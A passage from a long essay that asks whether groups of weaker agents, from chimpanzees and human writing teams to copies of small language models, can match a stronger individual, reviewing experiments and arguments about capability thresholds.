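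Better notes would reduce *h*. Some players began to mark which parts of a document others could skip, and a reader suggested having one in every few players only tidy up. But more explanation doesn't always help. In the discussion of the relay, one of its organisers mentions a different experiment, in which people passed on advice about using a tool. Passing on a theory of how the tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because they stopped experimenting too soon.

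The relay is weak evidence against Christiano. The players had little practice, many problems got little time, and Goldhaber thought there wasn't much to conclude about the larger question. The players were all able programmers, so the experiment tested short shifts and not low ability. It does suggest that short shifts can greatly hurt performance even when every worker is good enough to do the whole job.

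In a later experiment, Ought (2020) made the steps smaller and asked people only to check an argument. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported it with smaller claims and short quotations from the review, and a second expert chose quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument. The method accepted a claim only if the judges thought every step was probably sound.

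Ought analysed 2,722 judgements on 49 arguments. Judges who saw only a claim did no better than chance. With the more detailed arguments, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69 per cent of the time. But Ought chose the rule for combining the judgements after seeing the results, and other rules gave 59 or 55 per cent. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

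Some of the mistakes came from width. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The quotations seemed to support this, because the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". Someone who read the whole review would have known that he meant immature adults, since one of them had finished college. But the relevant remarks were spread over perhaps 5,000 characters of text, and no 200-character quotation could correct the impression. In another review, a paragraph about a woman's series of small humiliations made it clear that the critic liked the film, although hardly any single sentence showed it.

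The rules made this harder because the second expert could only quote the review, not explain what "kids" meant. Ought expected explanations and larger arguments to help, but hadn't yet tested either. Its experts had also read the whole text, so someone who had seen all of it was still choosing the parts.

In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, the defender of amplification expected good demonstrations that would settle the dispute within one or two years. When someone asked two years later, the answer was that progress had been reasonable but much slower than hoped. Neither side has a decisive result with human workers. The failures in these experiments don't refute Christiano's proposal, because the experiments involved dozens of people and short arguments, while his proposal could use an enormous number of workers.

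### What has to agree in a novel

A novel is far longer than a film review, and many things have to agree from one end of it to the other:

- Facts, such as names, ages, dates and who is already dead.
- What each character knows at each point, and what the reader knows.
- Causes, since later events have to follow from earlier ones.
- Characters' motives and ways of speaking, which should stay recognisable or change for a reason.
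- The narrator's voice.
- The ending, which has to answer questions that the beginning raised.

Notes can handle much of this. Television writers who share a series keep a "bible" of facts about the characters, where anyone can look up a birthday. If a novel of 100,000 words has 60 scenes, there are 1,770 pairs. A reader who spent 15 minutes on each pair could check them all for contradictions in about eleven working weeks. But there are 34,220 sets of three, and some faults involve many more than three scenes. A character can slowly turn into somebody else for no reason, even if any two scenes are believable together. Tone is even harder to check in pieces, as Ought's judges found with a text of a few pages.

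An interviewer quoted by the Wu Ming Foundation, the website of an Italian writers' collective, wondered why a group novel seems so strange when people easily imagine a group building a car or making a jazz record. One answer is that carmakers can agree in advance how the parts will fit together, so the people who build the engine need to know where the bolts go and hardly anything about the seats. But the chapters of a novel affect each other in ways that nobody can fully specify before writing them.

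### *A Million Penguins* and *Q*

In 2007, Penguin Books and De Montfort University invited anyone online to help write a novel. The wiki they set up for it, *A Million Penguins*, ran from 1 February to 7 March, according to *Exploring “A Million Penguins”* (2008). Anyone could add to the text or change what others had written, and nobody got credit for any particular part, according to Adweek. Creative-writing students moderated the site to stop people from endlessly undoing each other's work. A Penguin editor reported regularly on the novel's progress but, as far as Booktrust's *A Million Penguins* describes the job, left the rest to the contributors.

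The project had plenty of volunteers. De Montfort University's *A Million Penguins (analysis)* counts about 9,000 edits in the first three weeks. The result was lively but hardly a coherent story. Bruce Mason and Sue Thomas studied the project and called it "rude, chaotic, grotesque, sporadically brilliant", in a report quoted by the Institute for the Future of the Book. They admired it as popular creativity and discussed whether one busy contributor, YellowBanana, was a vandal or a genius. It probably fails the working definition of a novel, which requires coherence.

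*Q*, published in Italy in 1999 under the name Luther Blissett, shows that a group can do much better. Its four authors, Roberto Bui, Federico Guglielmi, Luca Di Meo and Giovanni Cattabriga, had started out as a postman, a bouncer, a librarian and a social worker in Bologna (The Guardian, 2003). The book became a bestseller and reached the longlist for the Guardian First Book Award. The plot needs careful control over who knows what, since a radical Protestant and a papal informer pursue each other across Europe during the Reformation, each trying to find out who the other is, as Words Without Borders summarises it.

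The authors later told Dazed that somebody has to write the first draft of the first chapter, which "takes a lot of humility", and that they then work on every piece together. They follow a plan that covers everything except the ending.

This organisation deals with each of the obstacles. The plan settles much of what must be consistent across chapters before anyone writes them, so the authors don't have to wait for each other at every step. Four people have only six links to maintain. Because they all work on every piece, each author knows the whole book and can spot a passage that doesn't fit. The wiki's contributors had no binding plan, and newcomers could rewrite any page without having read the rest. That approach works much better for an encyclopaedia, whose articles don't need to share a plot.

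*Q* may also have suited being written by a group. *Call Me Ismail*, in the London Review of Books, describes the novel's narrator as a man with many names and "no real character to speak of", whom its authors called a "narrative vector". Four people can keep up a narrator's voice more easily when it is barely distinctive.

Comparing two books is not a controlled experiment. *Q* was written by people who knew each other and had much longer than five weeks, while many visitors to the wiki probably came to play. Some of those visitors might have written a good novel under a better arrangement. But the difference is hard to explain by the number of writers, since the smaller group produced the coherent book.

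We can't learn much from either project about workers who are too weak to write a novel alone. The wiki's contributors were literate, and some were studying to become writers. Each author of *Q* could have written a novel alone, and members of the group later published solo novels. The group overcame the problem of width because all four could keep the whole story in mind, which weaker workers can't do. Ludwig points out that dividing a book's chapters among its authors isn't evidence of thinking by the group, because each may simply be doing an ordinary author's work.

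A closer test would be a relay in which each writer had ten minutes and never saw the whole book. Even those writers, unlike chimpanzees, would already know a language and have heard stories all their lives.

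## Do groups of weaker AI models match one stronger model?

Language models make this kind of relay practical. Researchers can measure a model's ability, run as many copies as they can pay for, and control exactly what information each copy receives. They can also give a group and a single model similar budgets, which is very hard to do with people.

Most of the experiments still compare a group with one copy of the same model. Far fewer test whether a group of weaker models can match a stronger one.

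### A million moves without a mistake

Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models that had to write out the whole solution usually managed five or six disks, and beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

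Meyerson and colleagues solved the 20-disk puzzle without an error, using gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model from OpenAI. Their system works like this:

1. A fresh copy of the model gets the position of the disks, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one.
2. It writes down its move and the position that results.
3. The system throws away any answer that is in the wrong format or longer than 750 word-pieces, because such answers are more often wrong.
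4. More copies answer the same question until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
5. The system passes the winning position to a new set of copies, which choose the next move.

When its answers were short, the model made a mistake about once in a thousand moves. At that rate, a single copy working alone would have less than a 1 in 10^455 chance of getting every move right. If errors are independent, the researchers' formula puts the chance at about 99.9 per cent when the group accepts a move only once it leads by three votes. Even if each copy were wrong one time in ten, a required lead of eight votes would give the group about a 98 per cent chance.

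The errors weren't quite independent. One move needed 18 votes to decide because some copies mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. In the examples Meyerson and colleagues print, the mistaken copies chose the same illegal move but wrote down the resulting position in two different ways, which split their votes.

The researchers split the task into single moves and supplied the rule for choosing them. The rule is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn, and in between to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. A short computer program could do the same. So this is an arranged group, like the chimpanzees in booths, except that these members might have found the rule themselves. Meyerson and colleagues say models suggest this strategy most often when nobody gives them one, presumably because the puzzle is famous and their training texts describe it.

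Meyerson and colleagues call the result a "multi-agent advantage", meaning a solution that a single agent can't reach. But the comparison is between one very long answer and more than three million short ones, which a stronger model could also have given. The small models made about as few mistakes per move as more advanced ones because every move was easy for both. The researchers chose gpt-4.1-mini because it was reliable and would save thousands of dollars.

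In a smaller experiment, the copies also decided how to split the problem. Some proposed ways to divide a multiplication into two simpler problems, some voted on the proposals, and others solved the pieces. With enough votes, they got every product of two five-digit numbers right and about 95 per cent of the products of two six-digit numbers. The researchers still designed the procedure, and schoolbooks teach a standard way to split a multiplication. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't be split like this, or can be split only in ways that are too hard to find.

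A novel may well be a task that can't be split among workers who don't know what came before, since a writer who starts chapter 13 needs to know what happened in the first twelve. In Towers of Hanoi, by contrast, the position of the disks contains everything the next worker needs to know. *LEAD* (2026), which uses the same one-move split as a baseline, counts it as an advantage that the model never sees the history, because old errors then can't build up in what it reads.

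### Which tasks suit a team?

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four agents on six kinds of task. They used nine models released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic up to 2025, and gave teams and single agents the same tools and step limit. In some teams, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their answers. In others, they discussed the problem, reported to a coordinator, or did both.

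The table shows average success rates over all the models. The last two columns give the change relative to one agent.

| Task | One agent (%) | Best kind of team (%) | Change with the best kind | Change with the worst kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on websites | 31.8 | 34.7 | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 66.4 | +6% | −11% |
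| Typing commands to run a computer system | 34.4 | 35.0 | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2 | 51.1 | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 | −39% | −70% |

Across all the tasks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3 per cent. The financial task suits a team because one agent can read the news, another can read company filings and a third can look at operations. The steps in the Minecraft tasks have to happen in order. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and finished. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to find the recipe and another to check the supplies, which every agent could already see, and so used up its budget on messages. Amdahl's law only limits how much extra workers can speed up such a job, but on a fixed budget they also made the result worse.

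Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to worsen performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. This threshold is rough, since their statistical model explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in results it wasn't fitted to.

The financial results also come close to the comparison needed to test the chimpanzee claim. Google's models averaged 28 per cent alone, and OpenAI's averaged 46.5. Teams of Google's models with a coordinator reached 74 per cent, so weaker models in teams easily beat stronger ones working alone. But teams of OpenAI's models reached 79 per cent, and despite the limit on steps, teams in the study used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as much text as single agents. Google's models also gave their teams a lot to build on, since they already succeeded on more than a quarter of the tasks alone.

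Kim and colleagues sort the errors made by teams of models into unclear instructions, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking, following a study by Cemri and colleagues that identified 14 kinds of failure. They also cite Gao and colleagues, who found that teams help less as models improve, and Smit and colleagues, who found that debates between models don't reliably beat asking one model several times. In their own experiments, coordination failures caused about four times as much extra work in teams whose members never communicated as in teams with a coordinator, but final error rates differed much less.

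Four agents are very few for testing a claim about any number of members. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports tests of larger teams building web applications. The amount of text per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose after that. This only measures how much computing each agent used, though, and a larger team might still have built a better application.

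### Mixing models or asking the best one again

A team can also combine different models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) describes a system in which six models propose answers and further layers of models read those answers and improve on them. Using only models that anyone can download, the system scored 65.1 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow general instructions. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, scored lower, so the weaker models together beat a stronger one on this test.

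However, the stronger model had only one attempt. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) describes an experiment that combined several answers from the best available model. This did better than mixing models on many tests, particularly when the mixed models differed a lot in quality. Mixing still helped in some cases. Hong and Page's simulation involved a similar trade-off between variety and ability.

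As a model gets more attempts at each problem, it solves a larger share of problems at least once. OpenAI researchers showed this for programming problems in 2021, and *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) studied it across several kinds of task. Someone or something still has to recognise which attempt is right. A computer can do that almost perfectly in mathematics, which makes mathematics a good place to look for problems that weaker models can't solve.

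### Five models and 68 open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and 652 of those listed on Thomas Bloom's website were unsolved in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test based on 68 of them, which Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty. A model has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

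Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. Five models had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, solved two, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Two successes are too few to show a threshold with Astra above it and the other four models below. If the successes had fallen at random among the 340 attempts, both would have gone to the same model about 20 per cent of the time. A model that scored zero out of 68 could also plausibly have an average success rate of up to about 4 per cent, which is higher than the 3 per cent Astra scored.

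Luck is a poor explanation of Astra's successes. When Epoch AI ran further attempts with larger budgets and varying set-ups, Astra solved one of the two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four. It also solved three problems that it had failed in the main test, one in two attempts out of four and the others in one out of three. So a single failure, even by the strongest model, doesn't show that the model can't solve the problem. A weaker model with a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt would usually fail if it had only one, but 22 attempts would give it a 90 per cent chance of solving it at least once. More attempts don't always help, though. Astra made 172 attempts at the remaining problems and solved none.

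The test doesn't cleanly compare groups with individuals either. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), every model could hand work to subagents, which are other agents working under its direction. A model that used them was running a small group and had to decide for itself how to organise the work. This wasn't enough for the four weaker models, at least on a budget of $300. Nobody tested many copies of these models with better organisation and the $220,000 or more that Epoch spent on Astra's attempts.

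Weaker models have sometimes caught up on other problems. OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten major open problems, including a proof that objects called nonsofic groups exist. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a comment that two weaker models, Sol and Fable, have since proved this too, in ordinary chat sessions. They had an advantage, because by then somebody knew the question was worth asking, and choosing a promising question may be a large part of the work.

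By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. A list of problems beyond the reach of current models can therefore go out of date quickly, but OpenAI's proofs didn't come from groups of weaker models.

### Teams that write fiction

Stories are harder to judge than mathematical proofs, but two experiments from 2026 come closer to testing the original claim about novels. In *From Personas to Plot*, Ho, Aluru and colleagues (2026) had a team of models write stories of about 100 pages (50,000 to 60,000 words), the length of a short novel. Copies of a fairly small model, Gemma 4, each played a character and proposed what that character would do next. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sent back proposals that were vague, repetitive or out of character. Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 4.7 then chose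 among the proposals and wrote the next paragraph.

The team also kept a shared record of facts, like a television series' bible, including whether a character called Lucia was still holding back evidence. The researchers noticed that the characters began to repeat themselves after about 15 steps, so the system replaced any goal that took longer. Every 40 steps it moved the plot into a new area, for example from a conflict at work to one in the family.

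Two other models judged the stories. On average, they made 86 criticisms of each long story by the team and gave it 79.6 out of 100. They made 201 criticisms of each long story that Opus 4.7 wrote alone and gave it 71.0. Ho and colleagues read samples without knowing which system had written them, and agreed with more than four in five of the judgements.

This is good evidence that organisation helps with long fiction, but it doesn't show that weak writers can match a strong one, because Opus 4.7 wrote all of the prose. A test of that would have Gemma write the paragraphs too and compare its stories with Opus's. The single model also had to write its story in one pass, without notes or a critic, so the gain may come from notes and several drafts rather than from several writers. There were only five stories of each length. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*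 (2026) describes a larger design, with 100 prompts for stories of up to 50,000 words and one model doing all the planning and writing within each comparison.

In *LLM Review* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), three copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model and a weak writer, each wrote a science-fiction story of about 300 words. They commented on each other's first drafts, then revised their own without seeing the others' revisions. A larger model scored the results at about 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.5 for one copy that wrote a story in a single attempt. Li and colleagues also report that small models organised this way can beat larger models working alone.

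Single copies' scores varied far more than the groups' scores, so much of the gain may come from avoiding bad stories rather than from writing better stories than a single copy's best. Groups did slightly worse when their members kept reading each other's latest drafts, and Li and colleagues think this made the stories too similar. A 300-word story also avoids the main problem with a novel, because every member can read all of it at once.

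### The dispute over collective AI

Some researchers expect the most capable AI to be a group. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social organisation rather than better individual brains. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people and AI agents working together, with "intelligence growing like a city".

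They also describe research in which single models, such as DeepSeek-R1, worked through hard problems by producing something like a debate between several points of view. Encouraging this made the models more accurate. Developers had rewarded them only for right answers, not for debating.

This finding supports the view that debate helps reasoning, but it somewhat weakens the case that the future belongs to groups. If one model can supply all sides of a debate, it gets some of the benefits of a group without members having to exchange messages.

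In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task humans routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that individually fall short of it. One reason is that firms will often prefer a cheap specialist to an expensive model that can do everything. Another is that AI agents can exchange information much faster than people, and one coordinator can deal with all of them directly, so they may not need the deep hierarchies in which messages between people get lost. They want safety researchers to prepare for this possibility.

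Their test for a patchwork AGI is whether a network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of fields. Such a network would have a new kind of ability, which adding more members can't produce, according to the chimpanzee claim. But their example doesn't meet this standard. One agent searches for company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse them, and a coordinator writes the report. The members differ mainly in their tools, so a single agent with all the tools might do the whole job.

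In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, the physicist and network scientist Holme admires Evans and his colleagues but finds their argument hollow. He says that groups can also be collectively stupid, and that science already produces less per unit of effort than it used to. Collective intelligence may have brought people to their present level of knowledge, but collective stupidity may now roughly cancel it out. If so, groups of AI agents trained on that knowledge would get stuck where people are. Holme presents this as a possibility that nobody has ruled out.

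Kim and colleagues found large gains on one task, large losses on another and an average near zero. These results fit Holme's picture quite well, though Holme gives no measurements. They also fit the view of Evans and colleagues, who say that agents need well-designed institutions and that almost nobody has applied a century of research on human organisations to AI reasoning. The average covers four simple kinds of team, so we can infer little from it about the best possible team.

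Holme also thinks people should stop basing arguments about AI on analogies with human society, because AI needn't keep resembling it. This objection would apply equally to the argument from chimpanzees to superintelligence, which depends on an analogy at step 4.

### Even weak models have read novels

A chimpanzee starts with no language and no stories, while developers train even small language models on enormous amounts of human writing, which normally includes fiction. This seriously limits what the experiments can show about the chimpanzee claim. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, is a weak writer, but it can produce a 300-word story alone, and its copies can read each other's comments. Evans and colleagues describe the training as a strength, because the models take in what human societies have built up over thousands of years.

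A group of small models is therefore more like a class of weak students than a troop of chimpanzees. Its members lack accuracy, memory and judgement, and votes, notes and critics can partly make up for those. The experiments can't show whether organisation could make up for having no language, because the models already have language. A closer equivalent to the chimpanzees would be a very large group of models trained without any human language and left to develop a language and then a story.

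## What would count as a real threshold?

A group may fail at a task because its members are too weak to do it in any number, or because the group is too small, too slow or badly run. The claim about chimpanzees is that a threshold exists, meaning a level of individual ability below which adding more members never produces a given capability. The alternative is that weak members could do the job in principle, but only in numbers larger than anyone could ever assemble.

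Let *N*(*a*) be the smallest number of agents of ability *a* that can do a task in a fixed time under some organisation. The task has a threshold at ability *a*\* if no number of agents with ability below *a*\* can do it in that time, however they are organised. Without a threshold, *N*(*a*) may become enormous as ability falls, but it always exists.

A real threshold is easy to confuse with a limit that moves as the population grows. In Henrich's model of copying, ten billion learners can build up skills as long as the typical loss is less than about 23.6 times the spread between learners. With 10^80 learners, that limit rises to about 185, but somebody who had never seen a population larger than ten billion might take 23.6 for a threshold. In majority voting, the threshold stays at one half, and extra voters only make the change there more abrupt.

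### Four tests

A real threshold should pass four tests:

- It persists as numbers grow without limit.
- It survives better organisation and external memory. A reader who can consider only 29 statements at once misses a contradiction among 30, but written notes solve the problem, so this isn't a threshold.
- Training doesn't remove it. The chimpanzees in Zambia that learned to work the peanut machine from a trained demonstrator had lacked a method, not the ability to use one.
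- Someone can state it before the outcome is known. If the threshold is "whatever humans have and chimpanzees lack", it predicts nothing about any other animal or machine.

Logic gates provide an example. Suppose the chimpanzees in booths could learn only two rules, to pull the lever when both lamps are lit or to pull it when at least one is. No number of them could signal that *exactly* one of two lamps is lit, because lighting another lamp never makes any of them stop pulling. We can prove this in advance for any wiring. But the limit disappears if the trainers pair each original lamp with a second one that lights up when the original is dark. Anyone stating a threshold therefore has to specify what the group gets from outside.

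### The tests applied to the three readings

The claim about unaided chimpanzees does best on the test of training. Viki, Nim and Kanzi had far more help than chimpanzees could give each other, and none came close to telling a story. The claim also passes the test of organisation and memory, but partly by definition, because any scheme humans introduce doesn't count. A defender can state the claim in advance by predicting, for example, that no chimpanzee group of any size will develop signals for absent events and combine them in new ways. The test of numbers remains open, because researchers have watched groups of dozens, and a much larger group would include rarer inventors.

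The claim that chimpanzees could never write a novel, however they were organised, fails because a million of them working levers could in principle produce one, though it would take about 41,000 years. The workers must still follow a simple rule with few enough errors, but that threshold is low enough that pigeons might meet it.

Even if the members face a real threshold, the claim about a changing population can be false, because their descendants may cross it, as the descendants of our ape ancestors did.

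### Where might the threshold be?

The least demanding candidate is a non-zero chance of producing a useful step. It is sharp, but it excludes almost nobody, since even random typing has some chance of producing the next sentence.

Researchers could look for a sudden drop in success rates, although failures alone can't prove that a chance is exactly zero. In an invented example, 40 per cent of chimpanzees discover how to open a two-step box, 8 per cent a three-step box and 1.6 per cent a four-step box. Each added step divides the success rate by five, so about 0.32 per cent should open a five-step box. If that pattern held, a thousand chimpanzees would all fail only about 4 per cent of the time, and ten thousand failures would be very strong evidence of a sharp limit. If about three in a thousand succeeded, the difficulty would be rising gradually.

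The mathematics is most precise about when errors are rare enough to correct. An error rate of one half is the only limit that holds for every design. Von Neumann's limit of one failure in six isn't a real threshold, because components with more inputs tolerate more failures. Researchers could test whether a real group has such a limit by varying its members' error rate. If the limit is sharp, larger groups will do better than smaller ones below a fixed error rate and worse above it. If accuracy instead levels off at different heights as groups grow, the members are probably making the same mistakes.

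An unaided group also has to keep what it makes. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen published a model of molecules that copy themselves imperfectly, and the same arithmetic applies to a story that people retell. Suppose the story has *L* parts, each retelling spoils any given part with probability *u*, and the correct version gets *s* times as many retellings as damaged ones. The correct version survives only if

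*s*(1 − *u*)^*L* > 1.

If *s* is 2 and tellers spoil each part 5 per cent of the time, the longest story that lasts has 13 parts. At 1 per cent it has 68, and at 0.1 per cent about 690. More tellers don't help in this model, so each length of story has a real threshold of accuracy. But the maximum length increases smoothly with accuracy, so a slightly more accurate species can keep only slightly longer stories.

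*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* favours a third candidate, cumulative culture, but acknowledges that chimpanzees have a little of it. A small difference in learning could still have a huge effect. Suppose each skill that a group keeps leads on average to *r* further skills that it also keeps. If *r* is below 1, one initial skill produces a total of 1/(1 − *r*) skills, which is 2 when *r* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If *r* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. A gradual improvement in learning can therefore cause a sudden change in results. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets out a similar argument from evolution. Humans are vastly more successful than other hominids although little evolutionary time separates them, which suggests a jump in the returns to intelligence, if not in intelligence itself.

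But *r* also depends on the group's size and how well its members are connected, so this may be a threshold for groups rather than for individuals. An experiment could start groups of different sizes with the same skills and follow them over many generations of learners. If larger groups levelled off somewhat higher, the effect of size would be gradual. If groups of slightly better learners kept improving while groups of slightly worse ones stopped, whatever their size, that would be evidence for a sharp threshold in individual ability.

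History may be a poor guide to when our ancestors crossed this threshold. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), the physicist David Deutsch argues that they could already copy complex behaviour by working out its purpose, yet made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years. He blames cultures that punished new ideas. That explanation is speculative, and small populations might explain some of the delay. But if he is right that the ability came first, a species can cross the threshold long before its tools improve.

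The last candidate is the ability to handle arbitrary procedures. There is a sharp line for following them, because a set of simple operations is either enough for every computation or it isn't, and chimpanzees can probably perform a set that is enough. Whether there is a similar line for devising procedures is unclear. Researchers could set puzzles whose shortest solutions take 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps, and allow unlimited time and notes. If ability is gradual, some more individuals should fail each time the length doubles. If there is a threshold, some individuals should get stuck at a short length however long they have, and the rest should be able to solve longer puzzles for as long as they have time.

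### Have humans already crossed the last threshold?

Deutsch, who founded quantum computing, thinks humans are in the group that can always continue. He calls people universal explainers, meaning they can understand anything that can be understood.

Deutsch's argument is partly about hardware. He holds that all thinking is computation, and that a brain with enough time and memory can carry out any computation. So humans can think whatever an artificial general intelligence can think, and technology can supply whatever speed and memory they lack. The other part is about software. People create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and Deutsch sees no limit to what they can explain this way.

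In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch responds to the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that aliens may understand something as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. He argues that if a concept needed a special piece of brain, that piece would still work by exchanging signals with the rest of the brain. An artificial device could compute the same signals, so we could attach one and acquire the concept.

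Deutsch regards storytelling, and so novel writing, as the same kind of creative activity as forming an explanation. He says in the same interview that a wolf can enact a chase more complicated than any campfire story about it, but can't tell the story. On his view, chimpanzees lack the program for this. He guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if somebody transferred the program into it neuron by neuron, though he thinks this would be highly immoral.

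If Deutsch is right, nothing can surpass humans in the way that humans surpass chimpanzees, though a machine might think much faster than humans do.

The hardware part of Deutsch's argument can't establish this on its own, because ape brains, NAND gates and chimpanzees in booths can also carry out any computation, given enough time, memory and the right program. Deutsch accepts this for apes, so his argument depends on whether the *human* program is unlimited, which the theory of computation doesn't settle.

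Patel tries to find a limit by citing a literacy survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of Americans couldn't do tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip. He asks whether these people could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch replies that, apart from people with damaged brains, they lack the relevant culture or don't want it enough to acquire it. He compares them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never put in the effort. This may be true of many of them, but if every failure is put down to culture or motivation, no failure can count against the thesis. Deutsch also rejects testable targets as a way of building a true thinking machine, and expects us to recognise one when we see it. His threshold therefore does badly on the test of being stated in advance.

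Commenters in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a LessWrong discussion, object that only a machine with infinite memory is universal. They argue that limited memory also limits which theories a mind can consider, so a difference in quantity can amount to a difference in kind. Deutsch replies that we can extend our memory, as we already do with pencil and paper. One commenter answers that he could use an endless notebook to compute something enormous without understanding the result, because the understanding would belong to him and the notebook together. He adds that he might come to understand anything if engineers slowly added hardware to his brain until it felt like part of him. But he couldn't explain it to his present self, any more than he could explain to himself as a small child what group theory implies about semiconductors.

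The claim about groups concerns agents of a fixed kind, and humans with added thinking hardware are no longer the same kind of agent. Deutsch's strongest case is for what humans could become able to think, which is indirect reach in Bostrom's terms, whereas the claim about chimpanzees and its human version are about direct reach.

Others use Deutsch's thesis to separate people from today's AI. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* argues that language models remix their training texts and don't create explanatory theories. Models have now proved theorems that mathematicians had left open, which makes their work harder to dismiss as remixing, though a new proof doesn't necessarily contain a new explanation.

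### Talents that humans may lack

Bostrom thinks humans can probably have only a tiny part of the thoughts and experiences that are possible, and he sees no reason why our biology should limit us less than other animals' biology limits them. In *Superintelligence* he points to people who are generally capable but can't recognise or hum a simple tune. If a person can lack one talent because a circuit is missing, humans as a species may lack other talents for the same reason.

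The discussion under *Superintelligence 5* mentions a possible example from Yudkowsky, a "codic cortex" that would understand computer code as easily as our visual system interprets a scene. A mind that had one would simply see the errors in a program. Programmers already know how to prove that a program has no implementation errors, but it takes so much work that they usually skip it and fix the errors later.

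That would be a huge advantage, but it isn't clearly a threshold, because humans can do the same job more slowly with notes and tools. Bostrom's broader suggestion is harder to assess. Anyone who could describe a thought that humans can't think would already be partway to thinking it, so our lack of examples is only weak evidence that no such thoughts exist.

Vinding thinks this kind of speculation underrates what people already understand. He quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who considers a computer built around a star. We could calculate how much computing it could do and how long its messages would take to reach other stars. Chimpanzees can't describe human science in a similar way. This is a fair point about general understanding, but knowing a system's limits doesn't enable us to do what it does. For example, a person may know how fast a chess program runs without being able to predict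 its moves.

Vinding also uses chess ratings to argue that the human range is wide. Beginners rate about 300, and the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would rate about 3600, so the best human would be much closer to perfection than to a beginner. However, chess has a ceiling, since nobody can do better than make no mistakes, and science and fiction have no obvious ceiling of this kind.

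Miles proposes a different ceiling in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*. He argues that natural selection stops favouring greater intelligence once culture takes over. Even if he is right, this limits only minds that evolve naturally, not machines that people design.

The analogy with chimpanzees also rests on a single case, as *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out. Its commenters suggest several candidates for another divide higher up, including copying. A human expert takes 20 to 30 years to train, while a program might copy itself in seconds or minutes. In Henrich's model, a population that copies without loss never loses a skill, whatever its size. Such copying would make a group different in kind from human groups, even if its members were no cleverer than people. But humans already have part of this advantage, because books and software also copy well.

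### A proof that takes one day

A mind that is universal in principle may still be unable to solve some problems in practice. Deutsch grants that humans couldn't solve many versions of the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of places, within the age of the universe. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, note that the best-known exact methods would take centuries for a million places, and that dividing up such computations is often impossible or too expensive. But such problems are hard for machines too, so they separate a superior mind from us only if it finds a better method or a good approximation that we couldn't.

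Christiano explained in the discussion under *Superintelligence 5* why better methods matter so much. A mind that becomes 10 per cent faster does everything 10 per cent faster, whereas one that improves in quality may take about as long as before on most tasks but suddenly need far less time for a few.

His example was dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A network of 100 points has about 6 × 10^29 possible divisions, and checking a billion a second would take about 20 trillion years. Until the 1990s, the known fast methods guaranteed only about half the maximum number of links. Then Michel Goemans and David Williamson found one that guarantees almost 88 per cent. The time needed to guarantee 85 per cent fell abruptly from trillions of years to seconds.

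Another commenter replied that speed and quality can be hard to tell apart. For instance, a much faster search through possible designs may look like better judgement to an outside observer.

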